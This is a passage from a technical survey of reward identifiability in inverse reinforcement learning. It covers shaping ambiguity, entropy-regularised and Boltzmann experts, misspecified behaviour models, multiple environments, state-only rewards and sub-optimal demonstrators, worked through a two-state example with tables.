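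The formula has the same shaping terms as the one for an optimal expert, but λ log π(a | s) replaces the unknown shortfalls, so only v remains free. In the flat picture of the two-state fan, where rewards that differ by shaping share a point (x, y), an optimal expert that always goes to 2 is consistent with every point in a wedge, while an entropy-regularised expert that goes to 2 with probability 0.9 from either state is consistent only with the point (−2.20λ, −2.20λ).

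Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ. If the observer doesn't know λ, they can learn the reward only relative to it, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged. The point then becomes a ray from the origin.

Rare actions make the reward hard to estimate in practice. With λ = 1, a state-only reward of 2.44 in state 2 and 0 in state 1 produces the nine-in-ten expert. With λ = 0.1, the same reward produces an expert that goes to state 1 about once in 3.5 billion choices. Someone with a few thousand observations would see an expert that always goes to state 2 and would learn little more than the signs.

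### Differences in return

Every reward that fits the policy has the form λ log π plus shaping, so the policy identifies a linear function of the reward exactly when shaping does not change it. Shaping adds v(s) to every policy's return from state s. The entropy-regularised expert's policy therefore identifies the difference in ordinary return, without the entropy bonus, between any two policies with the same starting distribution.

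For "always go to 1" and "always go to 2", both starting in state 1, the difference is

r(1, go to 1)/(1 − γ) − r(1, go to 2) − γ r(2, go to 2)/(1 − γ),

which is 10 r(1, go to 1) − r(1, go to 2) − 9 r(2, go to 2) for γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 10 × 0.1 v(1) to the first term, and subtracts v(1) − 0.9 v(2) for the second and 9 × 0.1 v(2) for the third. These cancel. The table checks this for three rewards that fit the nine-in-ten expert with λ = 1, listing their entries in the usual order.

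| Reward | Return of "always go to 1" from state 1 | Return of "always go to 2" from state 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.30, −0.11, −2.30, −0.11) | −23.03 | −1.05 | −21.97 |
| (0, 0, 2.44, 2.44) | 0 | 21.97 | −21.97 |
| (0, 2.20, 0, 2.20) | 0 | 21.97 | −21.97 |

The first reward is λ log π, with v = 0. Under this reward every state has the same value, so the expert gains nothing by planning ahead. An expert that considers only the current step could therefore produce any policy that gives every action positive probability in every state.

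Differences in return are, up to scale, the only linear features the policy identifies:

1. Shaping leaves w · r unchanged for every v exactly when Σ w(s, a) = γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) w(s′, a′) for every state s, with the left-hand sum running over actions. These are the flow equations without the term for the starting state.
2. Let d be the occupancy measure of a policy that takes every action sometimes, in an environment where the agent can start anywhere. All its entries are positive. For a small enough ε > 0, d + εw is also positive and satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy.
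3. Since w = ((d + εw) − d)/ε, the feature w · r is a multiple of the difference in return between two policies.

There are n(k − 1) independent features of this kind, or two in the example. They include the advantage of every action under every policy, so they also determine which policy would be best without the bonus.

The policy does not identify the reward for any single action, or which of two states the expert would rather start in. It identifies the difference between the immediate rewards of two actions in the same state only if γ = 0 or the two actions have the same transition probabilities. If a robot in a corner pushes against the left wall more often than the right wall, it must get more reward for pushing left, because both actions leave it in the same place. When actions lead to different places, part of the preference may come from what happens later. Cao and colleagues describe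 separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

### The economists' version

Economists had proved much of this earlier for *dynamic discrete choice* models, where the randomness has a different source. At each step, the reward for each action is r(s, a) plus a random shock. The agent sees the shocks, which are always hidden from the observer, and then picks the best action. It gets no reward for variety itself.

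Kang proves that the two models coincide under suitable scaling. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, which is a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail. The probability that action a has the highest total of Q(s, a) and its shock is then exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The average value of the best action also equals the entropy-regularised value with λ = 1. Both models therefore satisfy the same equations and predict the same policy, so an observer cannot tell from a shopper's choices whether the shopper enjoys variety or has changing moods.

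Kang credits the non-identification result for these models to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Given the same transitions and discount factor, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by shaping. Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for regularised experts.

The economists' usual response, which Kang traces to the same 2002 paper and to Rust's work of 1994, is to fix the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In Rust's well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the economist supplies its cost instead of estimating it. The anchor determines everything else. If its reward is zero, the reward formula for the anchor action becomes

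v(s) = −λ log π(anchor | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, anchor) v(s′).

This is the linear system for the value of always taking the anchor action when the reward at each step is −λ log π(anchor | s). It has exactly one solution v, and substituting it into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

In the two-state example, taking "go to 1" as the anchor selects the third reward in the table, (0, 2.20, 0, 2.20). Taking "go to 2" gives (−2.20, 0, −2.20, 0). Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because every policy that fits some reward also fits one in which the anchor action's reward is zero.

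That is true in the environment where the observer collected the data, but the choice can matter elsewhere. Suppose the expert's real reward is (0, 0, 2.44, 2.44), and someone closes the road out of state 1, so that both actions there leave the expert in state 1. The two actions are now equally good, so the expert chooses each half the time. The anchored reward (0, 2.20, 0, 2.20) still gives 2.20 for choosing "go to 2", so it predicts that the expert will keep choosing it nine times out of ten. An economist who knows the cost of an engine has evidence for the anchor, but setting an unknown reward to zero for convenience is an assumption that data from the first environment cannot test.

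### Events of probability zero

Theorem 1 covers finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to very general spaces, including continuous ones, for problems with a fixed number of steps T and rewards that can differ from step to step. The shaping terms are then ψ_t(s) − E(ψ_{t+1}(s′) | s, a), where ψ_t is any bounded function of the state and ψ_{T+1} = 0.

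Continuous spaces create a new kind of ambiguity. If a robot chooses a force from a continuous range, the probability that it applies exactly 2 newtons is zero, so changing the reward for that one force changes neither the return of the expert's policy nor anything an observer could see. By Theorem B.2, two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by shaping plus a term that is zero with probability one along the expert's trajectories.

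Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the ambiguity described by the theorem does not depend on the unknown expert. Whatever the reward, an entropy-regularised expert gives positive probability density to every action, so the environment alone determines which events have probability zero.

The proof uses an exact formula for how far a policy falls short of the best regularised return. The shortfall equals λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's trajectory distribution and the best one. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same, so exactly one trajectory distribution is optimal. Shaping adds the average of ψ₁ over the starting states to every policy's return, so it does not change the optimal distribution. Conversely, if two rewards lead to the same optimal distribution, the logarithms of their action densities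 agree with probability one, and subtracting the formula for one from the formula for the other shows that the rewards differ only by shaping.

The phrase "with probability one" also covers states the agent cannot reach. If the observer knows the expert's densities in every state, including unreachable ones, the reward is determined up to shaping.

Many applications restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features, θ · φ(s, a). Corollary B.3 shows how to compute which changes in the weights can be identified in this case. Each feature, treated as a reward, has an advantage for each action the expert takes. A change in the weights has no effect on behaviour exactly when the corresponding combination of these advantages is zero with probability one. The average products of pairs of advantages form a matrix, which is the second derivative of the best regularised return with respect to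 θ, up to a factor of 1/λ. The weight changes that this matrix maps to zero are the unidentified ones, and they are the same for every θ. For example, a feature that equals 1 at every step has zero advantage everywhere, so its weight is never identified.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023, preprint 2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as the state and action, written R(s, a, s′). Cao and colleagues point out that this adds no new behaviour in a fixed environment, because the agent's expected return depends only on the average of R over the next states.

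Letting the reward depend on the next state adds ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a shop or a park with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the shop and 0 for the park has the same average as 5 for each. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves the average reward for each state and action *S′-redistribution*. The reward for a transition that never happens can take any value.

They then list the transformations of the reward that leave different kinds of data unchanged. The table covers five kinds, and the ranking of all policies comes from later work by two of the same authors. Each kind is unchanged by every transformation that leaves the one above it unchanged, and by others as well.

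| What the observer knows exactly | What can change without affecting it |
|---|---|
| How often a noisy judge prefers one short piece of behaviour to another | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| The Q-function of a known policy, or of the best one | Any S′-redistribution |
| An entropy-regularised or Boltzmann policy | Also shaping |
| The ranking of all policies by return | Also the scale of the reward |
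| An optimal policy that takes every optimal action | Also the sizes of the shortfalls, if they stay positive |

A *Boltzmann* policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(A(s, a)/λ), where A is the ordinary advantage function of the optimal policy. Such an agent plans as though it will act optimally from the next step on, whereas the entropy-regularised expert also takes its future entropy bonuses into account. The same changes to the reward leave both policies unchanged.

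The last row assumes that an expert with several optimal actions uses all of them. Any action the expert never takes must then be strictly suboptimal, so the feasible reward set loses its boundary. For example, constant rewards no longer fit an expert that always goes to 2. The assumption still doesn't identify any non-trivial linear feature of the reward, because the interior of the cone has the same dimension as the cone.

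Skalse and colleagues use the same ordering to decide whether data are sufficient for a purpose. Data are sufficient to compute something if every change to the reward function that leaves the data unchanged also leaves that thing unchanged. For example, an entropy-regularised policy is sufficient to find an optimal policy in the same environment, because shaping and S′-redistribution never affect which policies are optimal.

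Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones if the noise follows a known formula. When a judge prefers the better option more often as the gap between the options grows, the frequency of that preference reveals the size of the gap, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only the order. The order of three outcomes does not determine whether the middle one is better than an even chance of the other two, so noiseless comparisons can be too weak for finding the best policy in a stochastic environment. The advantage of noise depends on unlimited data and a judge who follows the formula exactly.

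The dependence on the next state matters most when the environment changes. Suppose two environments have the same states and actions but different transitions. Theorem 4.2 shows that for any reward R₁, there is a reward R₂ that is indistinguishable from R₁ in the first environment but has any chosen average values in the second, for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two.

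For example, "Go to 2" always succeeds in the two-state environment, so the observed policy does not constrain the reward for trying to leave state 1 and failing. That reward could be −1,000,000 or +1,000,000. If the attempt instead failed one time in a hundred, the action's average reward would be about −10,000 in the first case and about +10,000 in the second.

This is a worst case over all possible rewards. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action rules it out, although the ambiguity from shaping remains.

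### When the assumed model is wrong

All these results assume a model of behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) began to study which errors in that model an observer can tolerate, treating two rewards as either equivalent or not. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), instead measures how far apart the rewards are.

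The measure has to depend only on how rewards rank policies. Ordinary distance doesn't work because r and 1,000r are far apart but rank all policies alike, while 0.001r and −0.001r are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and S′-redistribution, rescale it to length 1, and take half the distance between the two rescaled rewards. The result is 0 when the original rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when the rescaled rewards point in opposite directions.

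They call an assumed model *ε-robust* to a different, true model under four conditions:

- any reward inferred from the true model's behaviour is within ε of the real one;
- the same holds when the assumed model is correct;
- the assumed model can produce every policy that the true one can;
- the two models differ for at least some rewards.

Some errors are harmless by this standard. If the observer assumes λ = 2 when the true value is 1, every inferred reward is twice the real one plus a shaping term, so the ranking of policies does not change.

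A wrong discount factor is much worse, as the formula from Theorem 1 shows. Suppose the true factor is γ and the observer assumes γ′. The observer's free term is v(s) − γ′E(v(s′)), which equals shaping under the true factor, v(s) − γE(v(s′)), plus (γ − γ′)E(v(s′)). The extra part affects behaviour, and it can be arbitrarily large because v is unconstrained.

For the nine-in-ten expert with λ = 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.89, setting v(1) = 0 and v(2) = −400 gives a reward that fits the expert under the assumed factor. Under the true factor, this reward equals one that fits the expert plus a penalty of 4 for each move to state 2, so its best policy is "always go to 1". The observed policy doesn't rule out this reward, though an observer who preferred small rewards would avoid it.

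Small errors in the policy can also matter. An expert that chooses "go to 2" 50.1 percent of the time from either state prefers state 2, and one that chooses it 49.9 percent of the time prefers state 1. Their rewards are at distance 1, the maximum, even though the difference in return between always going to 1 and always going to 2 is only 0.04λ for both experts. The measure is limited because it ignores the size of this difference.

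According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The two standard models of noisy behaviour disagree even in a simple case where the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 nine times out of ten but chooses evenly in state 2.

Under the Boltzmann model, the two actions in state 2 are equally good, so "alternate" and "always go to 2" have the same return. Under the entropy-regularised model, "alternate" has a return 2.78λ higher when starting from state 2. The expert's choices are more varied in state 2 than in state 1, so staying in state 2 brings a larger entropy bonus on the next step. For the expert to be indifferent anyway, leaving must bring more ordinary reward.

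By Theorem 1, every policy that gives each action positive probability in every state fits the entropy-regularised model for some reward. The same is true of the Boltzmann model, so if the reward is unrestricted, no such policy is evidence against either model.

People probably don't follow the standard models of behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means that a short delay matters more to them when it is near than when it is far off. People are also often sensitive to risk, while the standard models assume they are not. The paper also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behavior caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them.

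Learning the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward does not solve the problem. An expert that always goes to state 2 could be maximising a reward of 1 there or minimising a reward of −1. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner looking for the simplest combination of reward and model will always have degenerate solutions of this general kind.

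## What further observations and assumptions add, 2017 to 2026

An observer can shrink the feasible reward set by watching the expert under other conditions, watching other agents, or making assumptions about the reward. Each observation or assumption restricts the reward to a set, and the rewards that remain feasible are the intersection of these sets. How much an addition helps depends on how its set intersects the existing one.

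### Many environments, one optimal expert

Suppose an observer sees the same optimal expert in several environments with the same states and actions but different transitions or discount factors. Each environment gives a cone of feasible rewards, and the expert's real reward lies in all of them. No finite number of environments determines that reward if the expert's policy is the only optimal one in each:

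1. Every action the expert does not take then has a positive shortfall. Let δ be the smallest shortfall in any of the environments, and let γ be the largest discount factor.
2. Changing each entry of the reward by at most ε changes the value of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ), so it changes any advantage by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. If this is less than δ, the expert's policies remain optimal everywhere. A small ball around the real reward therefore lies inside every cone.

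In the two-state environment, the reward (0, 0, 1, 1) gives both unused actions a shortfall of 0.9. The observer cannot rule out any reward whose entries are all within 0.045 of the corresponding entries of this one.

Extra environments still remove much of the ambiguity, including most of the freedom due to shaping. The reward (0, −9, 11, 2) differs from (0, 0, 1, 1) only by shaping when γ = 0.9, so an expert that always goes to state 2 is optimal under both. When γ = 0.5, the −9 for entering state 2 outweighs the later gains, so observing the same expert there rules this reward out. The intersection of the two cones still has all four dimensions, but its lineality space has shrunk from a plane to the line of constant rewards.

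The result seems to conflict with 2017 work by Amin, Jiang and Singh on an expert who faces a series of tasks. Cao and colleagues summarise that work as showing that suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant. With an optimal expert, this must mean that the reward can be identified to any desired accuracy.

Suppose three states give rewards of 0, ρ and 1 per step, where ρ is an unknown number between 0 and 1, and the expert stays forever in whichever one it enters. From a fourth state, the expert can either enter the middle state or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The expert takes the gamble if p is above ρ. An observer who can set p can start at 0.5 and halve the range of possible values of ρ with each environment, so ten environments locate ρ to within 0.001. The range never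 shrinks to a point unless the observer happens to choose p = ρ and the expert shows its indifference by randomising.

### Two discount factors or two environments

An entropy-regularised expert reveals more because the set of rewards that fit its policy is an affine subspace. If the regularisation strength λ is known, one policy determines the reward up to shaping in its environment. A second policy, from a different environment, determines the reward up to shaping in that environment, so two rewards can fit both policies only if their difference is a shaping reward in both environments.

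In the two-state example with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, let v be the potential for the first discount factor and w the potential for the second. The difference between two candidates must satisfy v(s) − 0.9 v(s′) = w(s) − 0.5 w(s′) for every move from s to s′. Comparing moves from different states to the same destination gives

v(1) − v(2) = w(1) − w(2).

Comparing moves from the same state to different destinations gives

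0.9(v(1) − v(2)) = 0.5(w(1) − w(2)).

Both equations hold only if v(1) = v(2) and w(1) = w(2), so the candidates differ by a constant.

The reward then follows from the two policies. Suppose λ = 1, and the expert goes to state 2 with probability 0.9 when γ = 0.9 and with probability 0.772 when γ = 0.5, from either state. The log-odds are 2.197 and 1.221. Let D be the value of state 2 minus the value of state 1. D is the same under both discount factors because the expert's choices do not depend on its current state. Each log-odds is γD plus a contribution from the immediate reward that does not depend on γ, so the two log-odds differ by (0.9 − 0.5)D, which gives D = 2.44. At γ = 0.9, γD is 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.197. This equals the whole log-odds, so the immediate reward is the same for both actions. The reward is therefore (0, 0, 2.44, 2.44) plus a constant. The rewards (0, 2.20, 0, 2.20) and (−2.30,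 −0.11, −2.30, −0.11) also fit the first policy, but they predict a probability of 0.9 at γ = 0.5 too, instead of the observed 0.772.

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues' paper covers the general case. They call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the only rewards that are shaping in both are constants. Given a policy from each environment in such a pair, either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant or no single reward fits both. In the example, no single reward fits if the difference in log-odds between the two states is not the same under both discount factors.

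In 2022 Rolland and colleagues stated the condition in terms of the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check with linear algebra. The equations, one for each state and action, have 2n unknowns, the n entries of v and the n entries of w. Constants always solve the equations, so the rank is at most 2n − 1, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In the example, the rank is 3, as required.

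If only the discount factor changes, from γ to γ′, the equations require that, in each state, z = γv − γ′w has the same expected value at the next step whatever action the agent takes. If constant functions of the state are the only ones with this property, v and w must be constant. If a non-constant z has it, with expected next value z̄(s), the potentials v = (z − γ′z̄)/(γ − γ′) and w = (z − γz̄)/(γ − γ′) solve the equations and are not constant.

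Suppose a driver goes from a depot to one of two customers and always returns to the depot. A function that is 1 at the depot and 0 at the customers takes the same value at the next step whichever action the driver chooses. The driver is at the depot every second step on any route, so its behaviour can't reveal how much it likes being there, however many discount factors we observe it under.

### Environments that are nearly alike

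A rank condition can hold and still be of little use if it is close to failing. If the second discount factor in the example were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the rank would still be 3, but D would equal the gap between the log-odds divided by 0.01, so any error in the gap would grow a hundredfold. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the second probability would change D by about 1.1, nearly half its true value, compared with 0.014 when the discount factor is 0.5. To measure this sensitivity, Cao and colleagues suggest checking the ratio of the linear system's largest singular value to its second smallest; the smallest is always zero because of the constants.

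In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proposed measuring how much two environments differ by principal angles, which are the angles between two flat spaces, in this case the spaces of shaping rewards for each environment. Both spaces contain the constant rewards, so the smallest angle is always zero and the second smallest is the one that matters. In the example, it is about 15 degrees for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.3 degrees for 0.9 and 0.89. The two researchers showed that the rank condition cannot guarantee a transferable reward when the observer has only demonstrations, because the condition holds even when this angle is tiny. They also gave a guarantee for pairs of environments that are different enough.

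They also studied the opposite case, in which an observer learns from one expert and wants to predict behaviour in a slightly changed environment. Suppose an attempt to move from state 1 to state 2 now fails with some probability, leaving the expert in state 1. The table shows how often the expert would still try to move under two rewards that fit the original policy equally well, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

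| Chance that the move fails | Prediction from (0, 0, 2.44, 2.44) | Prediction from (0, 2.20, 0, 2.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 1% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 10% | 89.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 90% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 90% |

An observer can use either reward to make predictions for failure rates of up to 10 percent. To find out which reward is right, the observer would therefore learn little from raising the failure rate to 10 percent and a great deal from closing the road.

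### When another agent is part of the environment

In a game, one player's policy is part of the other player's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and an entropy-regularised follower who responds to it. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward.

Suppose rangers patrol the north of a park half the time and the south otherwise. A poacher who gets 10 in the north when the rangers are away and 0 when they are there behaves like one who gets 5 there in either case. The poacher's choices reveal only average rewards under the rangers' policy. If the rangers moved to the north permanently, only the first poacher would leave.

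Lemma 2 of the paper proves that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed pair of policies lets the leader guarantee a good policy, even approximately. Bergerault and colleagues therefore let the leader vary its policy to draw out informative responses, in effect choosing the environments in which it observes the follower. They also give a rank condition for followers whose reward is a weighted sum of d known features. One leader policy can identify the weights only if the differences between the feature vectors of the follower's actions, averaged over the leader's policy, span all d dimensions. A follower with d or fewer actions cannot meet this condition.

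The leader does not need to distinguish between two follower rewards if, under both, the follower would respond in the same way to every policy the leader might use. The algorithm therefore aims for good leader performance rather than trying to recover the exact reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Assuming a state-only reward still leaves a cone of candidates if the expert is optimal. If the expert is entropy-regularised, the assumption can identify the reward up to a constant from a single policy. Theorem 5 of the paper by Cao and colleagues gives the equations. If the reward for each state is the same for every action, differences in the expert's choices can come only from the future, so

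λ(log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)) = γ Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)) v(s′)

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. A state-only reward exists exactly when some list v solves all of these equations.

In the two-state example, the right-hand side for "go to 2" against "go to 1" is γ(v(2) − v(1)) in both states. A state-only reward therefore exists only if the expert goes to 2 equally often from either state. No such reward fits an expert that goes to 2 nine times out of ten from state 1 but half the time from state 2. A grid of 25 squares with four actions gives 75 equations in only 24 useful unknowns, since adding a constant to v has no effect. Most policies that take every action with positive probability fit no state-only reward, so data can refute the state-only assumption.

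A policy estimated from data will almost never satisfy the equations exactly. Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for v, which in some sense makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible. For the expert above, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the log-odds of "go to 2" are 2.20 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Least squares sets v(2) − v(1) to 1.22, which contributes 1.10 to the log-odds in each state. The reward then has to favour "go to 2" by 1.10 in state 1 and "go to 1" by 1.10 in state 2.

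If a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant when only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action. This is the same condition as for two discount factors, so assuming that the reward depends only on the state identifies a reward in exactly the environments where a second discount factor would do so without that assumption. The driver's preference for the depot cannot be identified in either case.

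Fu, Luo and Levine published a similar condition in 2018, in a paper on learning rewards that carry over to new environments. They linked two states if some other state can lead to either of them, and required every pair of states to be connected by a chain of such links. According to Cao and colleagues, this statement leaves the role of actions unclear and, on some readings, is not sufficient. If there is only one action, for example, all states can be linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. Cao and colleagues prove that linking is necessary and sufficient if the transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

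We cannot always tell from the observed policy that the assumption is wrong. The reward functions (0, 0, 2.44, 2.44) and (0, 2.20, 0, 2.20) both fit the expert that goes to state 2 nine times out of ten, but the assumption always selects the first.

### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

The expert's behaviour is also more informative when the task has a fixed number of steps, because the expert's choices change as the end approaches. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, but one step earlier the next state matters too. If the reward function is the same at every step, these changes act like a change of environment.

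*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for deterministic transitions and rewards that can depend on the action. The expert has λ = 1 and discounts rewards but not the entropy bonus, so the probability of each path is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward. The observer can recover the differences in total discounted reward between all possible paths from a single starting state. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means recovering the reward for every state and action up to a single constant.

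The two-state environment needs only two steps to go from one to the other. If the expert starts in state 1 and γ = 0.9, the path totals are:

| Path | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 1 | r(1, go to 1) + 0.9 r(1, go to 1) |
| 1 → 1 → 2 | r(1, go to 1) + 0.9 r(1, go to 2) |
| 1 → 2 → 1 | r(1, go to 2) + 0.9 r(2, go to 1) |
| 1 → 2 → 2 | r(1, go to 2) + 0.9 r(2, go to 2) |

The difference between the first two rows gives r(1, go to 2) − r(1, go to 1). Comparing the third row with the first then gives r(2, go to 1), and comparing the fourth with the third gives r(2, go to 2), all relative to r(1, go to 1). If the reward could differ between the two steps, these three differences could not determine the six unknown numbers.

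This argument fails when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. An expert there chooses its actions uniformly whether all states give the same reward or one gives 10 more, so its policy does not identify even the total reward along each path.

Cao and colleagues extend the strong result to random transitions and a known reward at the end. In deterministic environments, they show that d + 1 steps are enough if the expert can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves. For the two-state environment, d is 1, which agrees with the calculation above. No number of steps is enough for the driver, because every path from the depot alternates between the depot and a customer.

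### Rewards that change rarely or share a few features

If the reward can change at each of T steps, observing an entropy-regularised expert in an environment with n states leaves Tn free numbers in the reward, one for each state and step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) narrows the set of possible rewards with two assumptions about how rewards change. For example, an animal might explore, then look for water when thirsty, then head home, so its reward would change only twice.

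Their first method finds the reward with the fewest changes. It starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards as long as a single reward function fits the policy throughout it. When no single reward function fits, the method records a change and starts a new interval. Each test solves a system of linear equations, and a bisection search keeps the number of tests small.

Finding the fewest changes is usually a hard combinatorial problem. Here the greedy method is exact because the length of the longest possible interval does not depend on what happens after it. If the values at the end of an interval change by δ(s), adding the shaping reward with potential δ to every step in the interval restores the fit and keeps the reward constant within the interval. The printed proof changes the reward only at the last step, so the reward would no longer be constant, but the result holds if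 the shaping reward is added to every step instead.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a windy five-by-five grid with 50 steps and five changes at random times. They scored agreement with the true intervals on an index where 1 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.

| Data | Agreement with true intervals | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 1.000 | 5.0 |
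| 1,000,000 trajectories | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 0.393 | 1.1 |

With less data, the method allows for more error in the estimated policy, so a simpler reward can fit, and the method finds too few changes, never too many. It needs millions of trajectories on a grid of 25 squares, so it is a demonstration of principle rather than a practical tool for studying animal behaviour.

The second assumption is that the reward at every step is a linear combination of the same few unknown features. The matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step then has low rank. Minimising rank is also hard in general, so the method minimises a standard convex substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

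Shehab and colleagues tried this on the same grid with two features, one for home and one for water. They learned a reward from the exact policy in the open grid and used it to predict behaviour after adding walls or sticky squares. With walls, the predicted policy gave sample behaviour an average log-likelihood of −1.2516, compared with −1.2495 for the real reward and −1.3236 for the better of two earlier methods. With sticky squares, the figures were −1.2438, −1.2223 and −1.2778, in the same order. These results support the assumption, but the experiment was set up so that the real reward satisfied it.

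### A second agent who makes mistakes

All the agents so far have been optimal in their own way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds agents known to do worse, such as a racing team's test drivers beside its professionals. The observer sees the policies of an optimal expert and of these other agents, and knows for each of the others an upper bound ξ on how much less reward it earns than the expert from any starting state.

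The rewards that make the expert optimal form the cone derived in 2021, where each reward is a shaping term minus shortfalls. The second agent incurs a shortfall each time it takes an action the expert never takes, so its total loss is the discounted sum of these shortfalls. Theorem 3 of the paper requires this sum to be at most ξ from every state.

In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, suppose the expert always goes to state 2 and a second agent, with ξ = 1, always stays put. Starting from state 1, the second agent incurs the shortfall A(1) at every step, for a total loss of 10 A(1). Since ξ = 1, this loss can be at most 1, so A(1) is at most 0.1. This rules out the reward (0, 0, 1, 1), whose shortfalls are 0.9. An agent that alternates between the states, also with ξ = 1, incurs A(2) at every second step when it starts from state 2. Its total loss is 5.26 A(2), so A(2) is at most 0.19.

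In the flat picture of rewards, the expert's wedge x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 shrinks to a small rectangle with one corner at the origin. The set is no longer a cone, because ξ fixes a scale. But the shaping directions remain entirely free, and constant rewards are still allowed because the second agent loses nothing under them. Excluding constant rewards would require a lower bound on the loss. Sub-optimal agents in the same environment therefore limit the size of the shortfalls, which an optimal expert cannot do, but they don't remove the ambiguity that a second environment would.

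According to Poiani and colleagues, a second agent greatly reduces the set of compatible rewards only if its loss bound is small and it behaves differently from the expert, since an identical policy adds no constraint. They limit rewards to between 0 and 1, so a loss bound of 1/(1 − γ) or more excludes no rewards.

### No optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator is given an upper bound ε on how far its average discounted reward per step falls below the best possible. The feasible set contains every reward that satisfies all of these bounds. The paper normalises rewards to sum to 1, which fixes the scale of ε.

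Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. Lemma C.2 shows that the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than its largest loss across the rewards still in the set. Theorem 3.5 gives a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary, which is that ε is below α/|Z|, where Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside Z.

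Suppose the first demonstrator in the two-state example always goes to state 2 and has ε = 0, with both starting states equally likely. It visits two state-action pairs. A new demonstrator that always stays in its starting state spends half its time in other pairs, so the simple test requires its ε to be below 0.25. The exact limit is 0.45, which is the new demonstrator's loss under a reward of 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else.

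The paper measures recovery by a *gap*, the most that the unseen optimal policy could lose under any reward left in the set. If the gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every reward in the set. The paper gives two bounds.

Theorem 3.6 bounds the gap by ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε, where d* is the occupancy measure of the optimal policy and d is that of a demonstrator. The bound also holds for weighted averages of demonstrators, with ε averaged using the same weights. Suppose the real reward is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and the only demonstrator goes to 2 nine times out of ten. Its distance from d* is 0.352 and its loss, which serves as ε, is 0.045, so the bound is about 0.40. The bound can be very loose, since a direct calculation gives a gap of only 0.055.

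To guarantee a gap of at most δ, Theorem 3.7 requires a demonstrator that rules out every reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The demonstrator need not be close to optimal. It rules out r̃ if the optimal policy beats it by more than ε − δ under r̃. Its loss under r̃ is then that margin plus the optimal policy's loss, which is more than (ε − δ) + δ = ε, so r̃ violates the bound on its loss. The theorem states the margin by comparison with another reward, under which the optimal policy is optimal and the demonstrator loses at least ε − δ.

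Visiting every state and action is not enough by itself. Under the reward (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), "stay put" and "alternate" both lose 0.225, and together they take every action in both states. The reverse reward, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), gives them the same losses, so the set contains both rewards. The policy that is optimal under the first reward loses 0.45 under the second.

Even when the gap is zero, not every reward in the set is useful, because the set always includes the uniform reward. The paper therefore also chooses the reward in the set that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be bad. Its experiments test the set and this selection rule together.

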